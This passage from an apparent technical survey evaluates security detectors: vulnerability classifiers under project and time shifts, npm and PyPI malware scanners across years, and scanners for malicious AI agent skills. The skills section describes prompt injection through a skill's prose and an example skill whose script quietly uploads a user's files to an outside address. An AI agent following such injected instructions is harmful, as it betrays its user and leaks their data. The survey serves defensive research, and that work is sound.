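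Distance is still a weak guide to individual errors. Using it to rank the model's wrong verdicts above its right ones gave an AUROC of only 0.593. If a team trusted the detector on the nearest 30% of functions and sent the rest to human reviewers, accuracy on the trusted part would be 71.6%, and the detector would flag a third of the repaired functions there. The paper calls that part safe, which would be hard to justify with these error rates.

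Later code was also farther from the training data than code from new projects (an average distance of 0.705, compared with about 0.65), yet the model made fewer errors on the later code. Distance measures how unusual code is, and unusual code isn't always hard to judge.

Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest that the direction in which code differs matters too. Only in the new projects, repaired functions lay closer on average to the centre of the vulnerable training examples than to the centre of the repaired ones. Unfamiliar macros and project conventions might push safe code towards the vulnerable examples.

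They tested this idea by ranking all 845 repaired functions in the test by their distance from vulnerable training examples relative to their distance from repaired ones. The model wrongly flagged 9.4% of functions (roughly 8 of 85) in the tenth farthest from the vulnerable examples, and 58.8% (roughly 50 of 85) in the closest tenth.

This could help reviewers decide which alarms to doubt, but it explains less than it seems to. The distances come from the same fine-tuned model that gave the verdicts, so the model would be expected to flag functions it represents as similar to vulnerable ones. The wrongly flagged and correctly passed functions also overlap heavily. Vulnerable functions made up 51.1% of the ten nearest training examples for the wrongly flagged functions and 46.0% for the correctly passed ones.

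Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) give more reason for caution in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*. They studied how changes in syntax, the words used in code, author, time and language affected models on seven programming tasks, but they didn't study changes in framework. When models had to recognise which problem a program solves, syntax changes lowered accuracy on one Python dataset by 12.6 to 15.7 percentage points. The study also tested nine methods for spotting unfamiliar code, and none averaged an AUROC above 0.585 on classification tasks when the syntax changed.

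One of the nine was also a nearest-neighbour distance, and it scored 0.576. The difference from 0.739 may come from the search for the best settings or from the kind of code change. Code from a new project has new content, while many of Shi and colleagues' tests used existing code rewritten without changing what it does.

In the problem-recognition task, a change of author moved accuracy by no more than 1.2 points, but a change in the words used lowered it by about 2 to 11 points. This suggests that unfamiliar names can be a bigger obstacle than an unfamiliar programmer, though neither result is about finding flaws.

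For vulnerability detection, Shi and colleagues tested only rewritten C functions from Devign. After changes to the syntax, CodeBERT's recall rose by 36.6 points and its precision fell by 18.1 points, while its F1 changed by only 0.2 points. The model was therefore flagging many more functions, even though the rewriting was meant to preserve their behaviour.

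## Do package scanners recognise malicious agent skills?

Existing package scanners do badly on agent skills. In the largest direct test, some missed about 85% of the malicious skills, while others flagged roughly 90% or more of the harmless ones. Detectors built for skills do much better, but they can raise many false alarms when the skills come from an unfamiliar collection.

An agent skill is a folder of instructions for an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. The main file, `SKILL.md`, explains how to do a task in ordinary prose, and many skills also include scripts and settings. The agent reads a short description of each skill when it starts. When a user's request matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and runs the scripts they call for. People share skills in public marketplaces, much as they share packages. One marketplace lists over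 3.18 million `SKILL.md` files, according to *LatentTriad* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

A malicious skill can do harm through its code, as a malicious package does. It can also do harm through its prose, because an agent may follow a harmful instruction even when every script in the folder is safe. Text that diverts an AI system from what its user wants is called prompt injection.

Sometimes the parts of a skill are harmful only in combination. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks for a backup to an approved folder and the skill's description matches the request, but a script uploads the files to an address in the settings file. A detector needs the task, the script and the settings together to recognise the theft.

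These studies test for malicious intent, so they bear more directly on malicious code detectors than the results on vulnerabilities or authorship do.

### Checking skills by running them

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The harmless skills are the most downloaded ones on ClawHub, a public marketplace. Of the malicious skills, 703 come from real uploads and 27 from the test suites of existing tools. The researchers generated the other 3,214.

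The 703 real uploads alone would make a poor test because they vary too little. Two accounts published 569 of them, and 609 of the 703 deliver malware.

The team kept a generated skill only if it passed a check:

1. Run the skill with a coding agent in an isolated container, and give the agent a request that fits the skill's advertised purpose.
2. Record the network connections, file accesses and programs started, along with the agent's written reply.
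3. Compare the record with a list of expected signs, such as a connection to a particular address.
4. Ask GPT-5.4-mini whether the expected behaviour occurred.

A skill passed if any expected sign appeared or if the model was at least 70% confident. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for harmful code, 91.9% for attacks that combine code and instructions, and 75.8% for harmful instructions. Two researchers then reviewed 300 of the accepted skills and found no wrong labels.

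This check is much stronger for code than for instructions, because harmful code leaves a record of what it did, while the verdict on instructions depends mostly on how the language model reads the agent's reply. A skill also passed if the agent noticed the harmful instruction and refused it, so some of these attacks never worked on the test agent. The check discarded instructions that the agent neither followed nor refused. Those that remain may be easier for a language model to spot, which could inflate the scores of detectors that use one.

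### Old detectors on a new format

Guo and colleagues ran five package scanners on the skill folders. They also gave each skill's text, including scripts, to six tools made to catch prompt injection or unsafe text. The false positive rates below come from the number of harmless skills each tool flagged.

| Tool | Made for | Recall | FPR | Recall minus FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit4Mal | packages | 36.2% | 6.1% | 30 |
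| MalGuard | packages | 15.1% | 0.1% | 15 |
| GuardDog | packages | 15.4% | 1.2% | 14 |
| OSSGadget | packages | 97.3% | 89.7% | 8 |
| SAP-DT | packages | 99.5% | 96.5% | 3 |
| MELON | prompts | 14.4% | 1.5% | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | prompts | 12.9% | 0.2% | 13 |
| NeMo Guardrails | prompts | 96.0% | 87.0% | 9 |
| DataSentinel | prompts | 99.7% | 99.5% | 0 |
| Attention Tracker | prompts | 100% | 100% | 0 |
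| Prompt Guard 2 | prompts | 26.2% | 31.4% | −5 |

None of these tools would be much use as a filter. Attention Tracker flagged every skill in the test, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged harmless skills more often than malicious ones. F1 again gives a misleading ranking. OSSGadget and NeMo Guardrails share the highest F1, 67.5%, but flagging every skill would score 66.4%. Bandit4Mal is the best at separating malicious from harmless skills, yet its F1 is only 50.9%.

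SAP-DT seems to be a decision-tree version of the cross-language package detector by Ladisa and colleagues. The benchmark cites their paper for it, although a table credits other people. SAP-DT flagged nearly every skill. It relies on file counts and text statistics, and skills are mostly prose and contain a different mix of files than packages do, so they may be very unlike its training data.

Not every failure is due to the new format. OSSGadget flagged 77% of the harmless packages in PyGuard's npm test, so it was a poor filter before anyone tried it on skills. GuardDog, by contrast, caught about 89% of the malicious packages in that test but only 15% of the malicious skills here.

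Guo and colleagues argue that each type of tool misses half of a skill, since package scanners look for harmful code and the other tools look for harmful text. The results for these 11 tools don't separate harmful code from harmful text, but the totals show that this explanation is incomplete. GuardDog and Llama Guard 3 also missed most of the generated skills with the kind of harm they look for. GuardDog detected 609 malicious skills of any kind, so it must have missed more than half of the 1,346 generated skills whose harm is purely in code. Llama Guard 3 detected 508 in all, so it must have missed well over half of the 1,300 generated skills with harmful instructions.

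One possible reason is that malicious packages usually act when somebody installs or imports them, while a malicious skill acts during the agent's task. Rules that look for suspicious installation code would therefore find little.

Combining the tools didn't help. Flagging a skill when either OSSGadget or NeMo Guardrails raised an alarm gave 99.2% recall but a 96.4% false positive rate. Requiring agreement between MalGuard and Llama Guard 3 nearly eliminated false alarms, but recall fell to 5% or less.

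### Harmful code and harmful instructions

For some scanners built for skills, Guo and colleagues do report separate recall for code and instructions:

| Scanner | Recall, code | Recall, instructions | Recall, both combined | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 23.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, with language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% | 36.6% |
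| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% | 9.6% |

(The three recall columns appear to cover only the generated skills, because including the real uploads would not fit the overall totals.)

Malicious instructions are harder for all four to detect, though only slightly for Sentry. The language models help a lot, but they also flag many popular, harmless skills. A harmless skill may install a helper program or ask for an access token, and whether that is suspicious depends on the skill's purpose, as it does with packages.

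Scores also depend heavily on which malicious skills are in the test. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, caught 87.9% of the real uploads but only 21.6% of the full collection. It is good at recognising delivered malware, which dominates the real uploads, but it caught only 9.1% of the real skills that steal credentials. AI-Infra-Guard did better on the full collection, catching 86.6% of it and 74.0% of the real uploads. Neither mix is obviously the right one, because scores on the real uploads mostly reflect a few campaigns and the generated skills reflect the team's own list of attacks.

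### Thirteen collections, many relatives

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public sources, including MalSkillBench, in *Malicious SkillBench* to test detectors on skills from collections the detectors hadn't been trained on. They first had to deal with duplicate skills, also a problem in vulnerability datasets.

Eleven of the sources supplied 8,414 malicious records in total. Removing exact copies left 7,562, and also removing copies that differed only in spacing or line endings left 7,539. Removing duplicates reduced MalSkillBench's 3,944 malicious skills to 3,430. Sources also overlap. About 73% of the malicious records in one smaller collection, Agent Skill Malware, have a copy in MalSkillBench, so a detector trained on one and tested on the other would be tested on many skills from its training data.

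The team then grouped skills that share a template. They replaced details such as names, web addresses and file paths with placeholders, and compared skills with this score:

similarity = 0.36*a* + 0.28*b* + 0.14*c* + 0.12*d* + 0.10*e*

Each letter is a number from 0 to 1. *a* is the overlap in three-word sequences, *b* compares word frequencies with extra weight on rare words, *c* is the overlap in structural lines, *d* is the overlap in words for actions such as downloading, and *e* measures how fully one text contains the words of the other. Two skills with values of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 0.9 would have a similarity of 0.74, which is above the cutoff of 0.68, so they would belong to the same family.

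This produced 4,588 families, of which 3,219 contain a single skill and the largest contains 146. Links can form chains, so two skills in a family may each resemble a third without resembling each other much. Skills in the same family share a template, but this doesn't show that the same attacker wrote them.

Another 34 texts were malicious according to one source and harmless according to another. The team dropped them, which left 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills.

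### Skills from unseen sources

Wang and colleagues trained simple text classifiers on the `SKILL.md` files, without the accompanying scripts. The best one used the frequencies of words and word pairs. Its macro F1 was 0.932 with a random split between training and test data, and only slightly lower, at 0.916, when each malicious family stayed entirely on one side of the split. It fell to 0.665 when the team held out three whole sources.

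The classifier still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from the new sources, but it wrongly flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones, up from 9.4%. Training and testing on equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills lowered the false positive rate to 43.3%, so the excess of malicious examples explains some, but not most, of the problem.

Even the high recall needs some caution. SkillHarm, one of the held-out sources, supplied 728 of the 839 malicious test skills. About 42% of its distinct skills share a family with skills from SkillSafetyBench, which wasn't held out, so the classifier had probably seen many of SkillHarm's templates before.

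Most of the false alarms also came from one source, though a different one. ATR Skill Security supplied 455 of the 545 harmless test skills and accounted for 293 of the 340 false alarms. The test is therefore good evidence about false alarms on this unfamiliar collection, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar collections in general.

Three ready-made skill scanners received the same `SKILL.md` files:

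| Detector | Recall | FPR | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% | 0.665 |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% | 0.349 |
| Cisco, local analysis | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.308 |
| SkillSpector, no language model | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.281 |

All three scanners scored below 0.377, the score they would get by flagging every skill. SkillFortify flagged harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones, even though one of the held-out sources is its own developers' benchmark. But the scanners couldn't inspect any scripts in this test, and SkillSpector ran without its language model, so the results probably understate how well they work on complete skills.

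### Keeping related skills together

Yu and colleagues' detector, LatentTriad, passes the user's task and the whole skill through a language model and stops before the model writes anything. It then classifies the skill from the model's internal numerical representation of the text. The team tested it with seven language models on 5,830 skills, half of them malicious, from five sources.

Each malicious skill had a harmless partner from the same source. The team grouped skills that were partners, came from the same original group or shared content, whether they were linked directly or through other skills. For example, if skill A shares a document with skill B, and B's partner is C, all three belong together. The team divided the resulting 1,954 groups into five parts, keeping each group whole. They trained LatentTriad on three parts, used one for development and tested it on the last, in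 rotation, so no group was split between training and test data.

F1 was 99.0% to 99.2% under these conditions, but this mostly reflects results on MalSkillBench, which supplied 90% of the skills. When each source counted equally, F1 was 93.0% to 94.6%. With one of the language models, Llama-3.1-8B, the detector flagged 17 of 2,621 harmless skills from MalSkillBench (0.6%) but 15 of 85 from two smaller sources, SkillsBench-1650 and ATR (18%).

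The team also held out one whole source at a time. Average F1 fell to 73.2%, and average recall was 76.6%. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 66.7%. If results were the same for every source, those averages would imply a false positive rate of about one third. Keeping families together stops a detector from scoring well by recognising relatives of its training examples, but it doesn't show how well the detector will work on a new source.

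In the same test, a simpler classifier based on Qwen2.5-7B's scores for the text had a lower F1 (58.7%) but a higher AUROC (0.88 against 0.80). It was better at ranking malicious skills above harmless ones, but its threshold worked poorly on the new sources. Some detectors of AI-written code had the same problem.

Changes in layout can also cause false alarms. When Yu and colleagues rearranged or padded 256 harmless skills without changing what they do, the false positive rate rose from between 32% and 41% to between 49% and 80%, depending on the language model. (These skills were a selected subset, with a high rate to begin with.)

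Results were more encouraging on 800 short artificial examples in ten subject areas. Each describes an operation in prose, Python, JSON (a format for settings) or a mixture, and the detector must judge whether the user's task allows it. Simple classifiers that use the model's state at the end of the text reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 on subject areas and a format that were both missing from training, so a judgement learned from code and settings can carry over to prose.

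That worked when the examples stated the operation fairly directly. In a harder artificial test, the model had to work out from rules and unfamiliar symbols whether an action was allowed. The full LatentTriad design, retrained for that test, did about as well as guessing (AUROC 0.49 to 0.53), even on the kinds of rules it had trained on.

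## Do detectors keep working as coding habits change?

Several learned detectors catch far less of the newer malware, even when the language and registry stay the same. A decision tree built on the features of Ladisa and colleagues caught 87% of the malicious npm packages published in 2021 but 39% of those published in 2023. Other tools, including IntelGuard, held steady. The cause of the declines is less clear, because the kinds of attack in each year's sample changed along with the way attackers write code.

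### Five years of npm malware

These results come from the npm comparison used in earlier sections, which has two versions. *Understanding NPM Malicious Package Detection* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 8 tools in 13 variants. The later version, *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, added IntelGuard and two other tools, for 11 tools in 16 variants. Both use the same 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages.

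The team started with 9,551 malicious package versions from five public archives and from security advisories. It fetched many from mirrors, which are copies of the registry that sometimes keep deleted packages. Removing duplicates and empty placeholders left 7,787. Three experts then reviewed each one, and the team kept it only if at least two judged it malicious, which removed another 1,367, or nearly 18%. The reviews took about 287 expert-hours, or 44 seconds per expert per package, which is probably enough time to recognize an obvious attack but not much for a subtle one.

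These are the overall results for eight of the variants. Most of the false positive rates are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Tool | Basis of the verdict | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | any sensitive call | 98.7% | 86% |
| IntelGuard | language model with retrieved reports | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | hand-written rules | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SAP_XGB | Ladisa features, XGBoost | 83.5% | 4.3% |
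| MalPacDetector, best variant | 24 yes-or-no features | 73.8% | 1.3% |
| SAP_DT | Ladisa features, one decision tree | 65.6% | 0.1% |
| Cerebro | fine-tuned language model | 58.8% | 0.4% |
| SocketAI | prompted language model | 44.4% | 0.7% |

The team also sorted the malware, nearly all of it from 2021 to 2025, by publication date. The next table adds GENIE, the rule-based tool with strict evidence requirements, and ProfMal, which combines analysis of a package's code and its behaviour when it runs.

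| Tool | Share of malware detected over time |
|---|---|
| SAP_DT | 87.15% in 2021, 39.49% in 2023, then a partial recovery |
| ProfMal | fell from 90.42% to 65.93% |
| Cerebro | 76.61% in 2022, 27.04% in 2024–25 |
| GENIE | between 3.79% and 72.17%, depending on the period |
| GuardDog | recovered to 91.42% in 2024–25 |
| IntelGuard | above 91% throughout |
| Packj, static mode | above 97% throughout |

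Packj's stability is worth little, since it also flags most of the harmless packages.

The declines were also uneven. The sample has 817 malicious packages from 2021 and 1,704 from 2023, so SAP_DT's overall recall implies that it caught about 73% of those from other years. For SAP_DT, 2023 looks like an unusually bad year, and Cerebro's worst period came later. If age alone were the problem, both tools would probably have declined gradually.

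### Has malware become plainer?

Researchers often blame such declines on concept drift, a change over time in how a detector's features relate to whether code is malicious. Guo and colleagues argue that npm malware became shorter and plainer until its features resembled those of harmless code, which they call "concept convergence". This is the opposite of the usual assumption that attackers have become more sophisticated.

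Malicious packages have come to make fewer sensitive calls, which arguably leaves detectors that rely on counts and text statistics with little evidence. A typical attack in 2021 made many such calls to collect the machine's name, the user's name and the environment variables (settings that often include passwords), then send them to a server with Node's `https.request`. By 2023, more attacks consisted of a single shell command, and the average number of sensitive calls per malicious package had fallen from 12.52 in 2021 to 6.82. In 2024–25, 12.6% of the malware used only one or two such calls, up from 5.1% in 2021. About half of these minimal packages imported only `child_process`, which build scripts also use to run commands.

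SAP_DT seems to depend on the older style of attack, in which a package both collects data and sends it out. It caught 79.3% of these packages, but only 3.2% of those with just one of the two behaviours.

The evidence that attacks became simpler is good. It is less clear that this is why SAP_DT failed, for several reasons.

The evidence does not fit well with Guo and colleagues' explanation that SAP failed because it had learned to associate scrambled-looking text with malware and attackers stopped encoding their code. The share of malware with encoded text fell from 16.6% in 2021 to 2.9% in 2022, but rose to 5.3% in 2023, SAP_DT's worst year. Even a complete end to encoding would have affected only a sixth of the 2021 malware, whereas SAP_DT's detection rate fell by 48 percentage points. SAP_DT also caught only about 26% of the malware in two other categories of disguised code, well below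 its overall recall, so a decline in those categories should have raised its detection rate.

Another problem is that SAP_XGB uses the same features and caught 83.5% of the malware, 18 points more than SAP_DT. If recent malware had become indistinguishable from harmless code on these features, changing the classifier wouldn't help. (Some of the difference is only a greater readiness to flag, since SAP_XGB also raises far more false alarms. These are also totals for all years, and the gap could be smaller in 2023.)

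The harmless packages also make convergence hard to test. They are the latest versions of popular packages, which tend to be substantial software, so the sample contains few of the tiny test uploads that short malware would most closely resemble. Such uploads caused most of the false alarms in Ladisa and colleagues' live scan. Their models treated near-empty packages as suspicious, so smaller malware might have been easier for them to catch.

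SAP_DT's starting point of 87% may also be too high. Ladisa and colleagues took their malicious samples from *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, which supplied 2,113 of the 9,551 versions that the npm comparison started with. Some of the 2021 malware may therefore be SAP's training examples, or near-copies of them.

Finally, the mix of attacks changed. SAP_DT's recall of 79.3% on the 4,144 packages that collect and send data implies a recall of about 41% on the rest. Even if all malicious packages in 2021 had collected and sent data and none in 2023 had, its detection rate would have fallen by only about 39 points, compared with the actual 48. A change in the mix could therefore explain much of the decline but probably not all of it.

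Training a new SAP_DT on malware from 2022 and testing it on malware from 2023 would help settle the question. If recall recovered, the features would still be useful and the problem would be old training data. If recall stayed near 39%, convergence would be a much better explanation. The npm comparison doesn't include this test.

### Training on old packages, testing on new ones

*MalGuard* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of PyPI, comes closer to a proper test of how detectors age. It trained detectors on 1,281 malicious packages from 2021 and 2022, then tested them on packages from 2023 and 2024. Each year's set had equal numbers of malicious and popular harmless packages. Two of the detectors, XGBoost and random forest, combine many decision trees, which here use features such as calls that open network connections or start processes. The third, EA4MP, is a fine-tuned language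 model that also uses information about the package, such as its metadata. The false positive rates below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Packages from | XGBoost recall | XGBoost FPR | Random forest recall | Random forest FPR | EA4MP recall | EA4MP FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 80.3% | 11% | 82.0% | 2% | 90.7% | 5% |
| 2023 | 59.0% | 9% | 59.3% | 7% | 84.3% | 19% |
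| 2024 | 53.4% | 12% | 52.1% | 20% | 70.5% | 26% |

All three detectors missed more malware each year. EA4MP kept the highest recall, but by 2024 it flagged about a quarter of the harmless packages.

Those false alarms matter for the convergence argument because plainer malware can't have raised the false positive rate from 5% to 26%. Each detector stayed the same after training, and its false positive rate depends only on the harmless packages in the test, so the rise must come from a difference between the harmless packages of 2021–22 and those of 2024. Ordinary Python code may have changed, or the sampled packages may have been of different kinds. The npm comparison used one fixed set of harmless packages, so it couldn't have detected a change like this.

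When Gao and colleagues trained and tested XGBoost on a mix of packages from all years, its recall was 98.4%. A team that tested only in this way would badly overestimate how well the detector would work on next year's malware. However, age does not explain all of the difference between the mixed and time-ordered results. The detector had many more training examples in the mixed test, while in the time-ordered test it had fewer than 1,300 malicious packages to train on. The mixed data may also have close copies of the same package in both the training and test sets. Training on an equally small number of recent packages would show how much of the loss is due to age.

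Gao and colleagues conclude that detectors need continual updates. That is plausible, and Cerebro's precision improved greatly after Zhang and colleagues retrained it on packages it had flagged. But the PyPI study doesn't test how often a team would have to retrain a detector, or how many new examples the team would need.

### Time or a change in the data?

A detector can score low on a time-ordered test for reasons that have little to do with time. The clearest example comes from security patch detection, the task of deciding whether a commit (a recorded change to a program's code) fixes a vulnerability. The same problem can also arise in malicious code detection.

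Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, fine-tuned CodeBERT on 88,687 commits to C and C++ projects, about a third of them security fixes. They split the commits into training and test data in three ways. The last column shows the share of security fixes the model missed when its threshold allowed at most 0.5% false alarms.

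| Test data | F1 | Fixes missed |
|---|---|---|
| random commits | 0.88 | 39% |
| commits from new projects | 0.76 | 69% |
| later commits | 0.58 | 88% |

The passage of time initially seems to reduce detectors' performance more than new projects do. To check this, the team trained new models on successive stretches of the data, using only the changed code. Each model was trained on a fifth of the commits and tested on a later fifth, and the window then moved forward by 5% of the dataset. F1 fell from 0.62 in the earliest window to 0.29 in the latest, although every model had equally recent training data.

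Loose and colleagues attribute most of this to changes in the dataset's contents. In the later windows, more of the test commits came from projects missing from the training data. Fewer commits were also linked to a public security advisory, so a smaller share of the test commits counted as fixes.

F1 falls when positives make up a smaller share of the data, even if the detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same. If 50 of 100 commits are fixes, a detector with 70% recall and a 30% false positive rate flags 35 fixes and 15 other commits, and its F1 is 0.70. If only 10 are fixes, it flags 7 fixes and 27 other commits, and its F1 is 0.32.

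This effect can't explain the last column of the table, because recall at a fixed false positive rate doesn't depend on how common fixes are. The model did miss a larger share of fixes among later commits. New projects alone raised the miss rate from 39% to 69%, and the later commits also include new projects, so new projects may account for a large part of the rise to 88%. That would agree with Ievtushenko and colleagues, whose CodeBERT also did worse on new projects than on later code. The remaining 19 percentage points could come from time, from still more unfamiliar projects, or from differences in how people labelled the commits.

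The same caution applies to the malware studies. Each year's sample depends on which archives covered that year and which campaigns they included, and a campaign can consist of hundreds of nearly identical packages. In the npm comparison, 340 copies of one attack would make up a fifth of the 2023 sample, so a detector that missed it would score 20 percentage points lower that year. Counting each campaign once would show whether detectors miss many new kinds of attack or one kind many times.

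### Did rule updates save GuardDog?

GuardDog did better on malware from 2024–25 because that malware matched its hand-written rules better. Guo and colleagues call it the only tool that truly recovered and credit updates to those rules, but their experiment can't show this because they ran every tool with fixed settings on malware from all years. They themselves write that the differences between years reflect the malware and not updates to the tools.

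They link GuardDog's recovery to a form of attack through npm's installation scripts, which rose from 2.9% of the malware in 2023 to 9.4% in 2024–25. They also attribute SAP_DT's partial recovery to this rise, but say that SAP_DT had not adapted. By the same reasoning, GuardDog's recovery should not count as adaptation either. The rise is also only 6.5 percentage points, so it may not fully explain either tool's recovery.

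GuardDog's results on older malware benefit from hindsight. Two of its 22 rules, one for installation scripts and one for suspicious web addresses, account for more than 90% of its detections. According to Datadog's *Announcing GuardDog 1.0, with npm support, new heuristics, and easier CI integration* (2023), the installation-script rule was added in February 2023, along with GuardDog's first support for npm. GuardDog's developers wrote that rule after seeing attacks from 2021 and 2022. SAP and Cerebro, by contrast, were tested on some malware that appeared after they were trained.

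The test data may also favour GuardDog slightly. Datadog's *malicious software packages dataset* supplied 935 of the original 9,551 versions, and GuardDog had found most of the packages in that dataset. But even if all 935 remained after cleaning and GuardDog caught every one, its recall on the rest would still be 88%.

Rules can go out of date much as trained models do. Datadog's *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026) says that the tool's earlier rules "overfit specific examples of malicious code", which made new malware harder to identify. Datadog replaced those rules with two broader sets. One identifies what a package can do, such as connect to a network, and the other identifies signs of an attack, such as the names of sensitive files. GuardDog then combines the matches into a risk score from 0 to 10.

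Updates probably help in practice, because a developer can read a rule, find out why it missed an attack and change it the same day. Datadog also tests GuardDog every night on known malicious and harmless packages. Because many of its more than 27,000 malicious packages are nearly identical, it groups similar malware and samples from the groups. The tests should reveal when a rule change breaks something, but they can't reveal attacks that nobody has found yet.

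A researcher could measure the value of updates by running GuardDog's rules from February 2023 on malware from the following year, then doing the same with each later version. This would test GuardDog the same way as a learned detector that is run on malware from after its training.

### Comparing new code with old reports

IntelGuard's detection rate never fell below 91%. Its design gives a plausible reason. For each suspicious piece of code, a language model writes a short description of what the code does, and IntelGuard searches its library for known attacks with similar code and similar behaviour. It weights the two equally:

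total similarity = 0.5 × code similarity + 0.5 × behaviour similarity

Guo and colleagues illustrate IntelGuard with a command that downloads and runs a file. Renaming the variables leaves a code similarity of only 0.42 but a behaviour similarity of 0.93, for a combined score of 0.675. The search can therefore still find the right attack when the code looks quite different. As long as the attack stays the same, a new coding habit should affect such a system less than one that counts characters and file types.

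IntelGuard's steady results from 2021 to 2025 are still weak evidence that it will detect future malware, because its library describes past attacks, including attacks from the years in the test. To build the library, the team searched the web for reports about known malicious packages listed in OSV, a public database. They kept 4,420 of the 8,024 pages they collected, choosing those that explained malicious code in detail. The npm comparison also used OSV to find much of its malware, so some of the retrieved reports may describe packages in the test.

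In IntelGuard's own evaluation, the team excluded packages it had used to build the library. The npm comparison doesn't describe a similar step. Five of IntelGuard's eight authors, including the first author of both studies, worked on the comparison.

A separate test partly addresses the concern about hindsight. The team ran IntelGuard on 959 malicious PyPI packages published after January 2025. The training data of its language model, GPT-4.1 mini, ended in June 2024, and the team says the attacks are also newer than the library. Recall was 98.75% and precision was 97.83%. IntelGuard can evidently recognise recent Python malware, but there is no matching test for npm, where its recall was already lower in the comparison.

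IntelGuard also scanned live PyPI uploads from July to October 2025 and found 54 previously unreported malicious packages. Registry staff confirmed 24, and the other 30 were already gone from PyPI when the team submitted its findings. Guo and colleagues don't say how many harmless packages IntelGuard flagged in the same period, so its precision on live uploads is unknown.

It's also unclear how much of the stability comes from the reports. On 1,028 malicious npm packages, GPT-4o mini missed 44 without any reports, and IntelGuard, which uses them, missed 24. The reports seem to have helped more with false alarms, which fell from 2.30% to 0.20% of the harmless packages. The two systems used different language models, though, so the reports may not account for all of the difference. Most of the detection ability didn't depend on the reports, just as most of PyGuard's didn't depend on its patterns.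 But SocketAI's low recall shows that a language model alone isn't enough.

A better test would freeze both the library and the language model at the end of one year and use only malware from the following year. Running the language model with and without the library would then show whether old reports help detect new attacks.

### Attacks outside server-side scripts

A change of habit can also move an attack to a place that a detector doesn't check. JavaScript runs in web browsers as well as on servers, and some malicious npm packages use browser calls instead of Node calls to insert content into web pages, for example to send visitors to a fake login page. Guo and colleagues found that the tools in their first version analyse server-side Node code and detected these attacks poorly. GuardDog caught 88% of the packages that steal data or run commands, but only 14% of those that tamper with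 web pages. Saying that a detector "works on JavaScript" is therefore too broad if people have tested it mainly on server-side code.

The detectors' other weakness is configuration files. Guo and colleagues write that no code-analysis tool can detect the 1,362 malicious packages whose whole attack is a command in `package.json`, npm's configuration file, and that better rules can't fix this.

Their own results contradict the stronger part of that claim. GuardDog missed 647 malicious packages in total. Even if all of those were configuration-only attacks, it would still have caught the other 715 attacks of that kind. It can catch them because its installation-script rule checks `package.json` directly, using a list of known legitimate scripts to limit false alarms. The gap does exist for tools that read only the code, and a detector for another ecosystem would need its own way of checking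 the files that run commands there.

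## What do detectors learn in place of security?

Many vulnerability detectors learn features that merely accompany flaws in their training data, such as a function's length, its variable names or the library calls it makes. Researchers have shown this with tests in a single language, usually C. On one popular dataset, a classifier that used only word counts came within 10 points of the best published F1 score. On another, a classifier that used 23 simple measurements of each function did as well as the best fine-tuned language model.

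Such shortcuts could explain some of the failures on new languages and projects, although few experiments directly link the shortcuts to those failures. The experiments below all concern vulnerable code.

### Edits that should change nothing

One way to look for shortcuts is to edit code without changing what it does. These two C functions behave identically:

`int total(int price, int tax) { return price + tax; }`

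`int total(int a, int b) { return a + b; }`

If a detector flags one and passes the other, its verdict depends on the names.

In an early systematic test of this kind, Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, applied 11 such edits to the test data of six detectors. All six were small language models for code, most of them near the top of a public leaderboard at the time. The edits included renaming, reordering a function's parameters, and adding comments or code that never runs. The test works like this:

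1. Train a detector on the original code and measure its score on the original test code.
2. Apply one edit to the test code and measure how far the score falls.
3. Apply the same edit to the training code as well, retrain, and measure again.
4. Apply a different edit to the training code, retrain, and test on the code from step 2.

Repeating this for every pair of edits gave these average changes from the original score, in percentage points:

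| Training code | Test code | Accuracy on Devign | F1 on VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | edited | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| same edit | edited | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| different edit | edited | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training detectors on the edit used in the test recovered most of the lost performance, but training on a different edit reduced performance further. The detectors had adapted to one edit without learning that such edits don't matter in general. Training on a random mixture of the other edits helped somewhat, probably because several were similar to the one in the test.

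Even these small losses matter, because the detectors' average accuracy on Devign was only 65.7%, and calling every function safe would score about 54%. The losses also varied widely between edits. Renaming reduced accuracy by about one point or less, while reordering the parameters reduced it by between 2.3 and 10.6 points, depending on the detector.

### Vulnerable code and its repair

Risse and Böhme's second test instead used code changes that should alter a detector's verdict. They paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version and tested detectors trained on ordinary data. Average accuracy was 43.4%, which is worse than guessing.

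A detector that always gives both versions the same verdict scores 50%. Three of the six scored between 50.3% and 52.7%, which fits that pattern. The other three scored between 29.4% and 41.4%. Their accuracy, precision and recall imply that they flagged nearly all the repaired functions but only 59% to 82% of the vulnerable ones. (The paper prints false positive rates of 82% to 85% for these three, which don't match its other scores.)

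Those three results are suspicious. Reversing every CodeBERT prediction would give 70.6% accuracy, which is better than the 57.1% it reached after training on such pairs. The vulnerable functions came from an existing dataset, while the team extracted the repaired ones from the projects, so a difference in how the two sets were prepared may have misled the detectors. It is safer to conclude that none of the six detectors could recognise a repair than that they were systematically worse than chance.

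### Questions that one function can't answer

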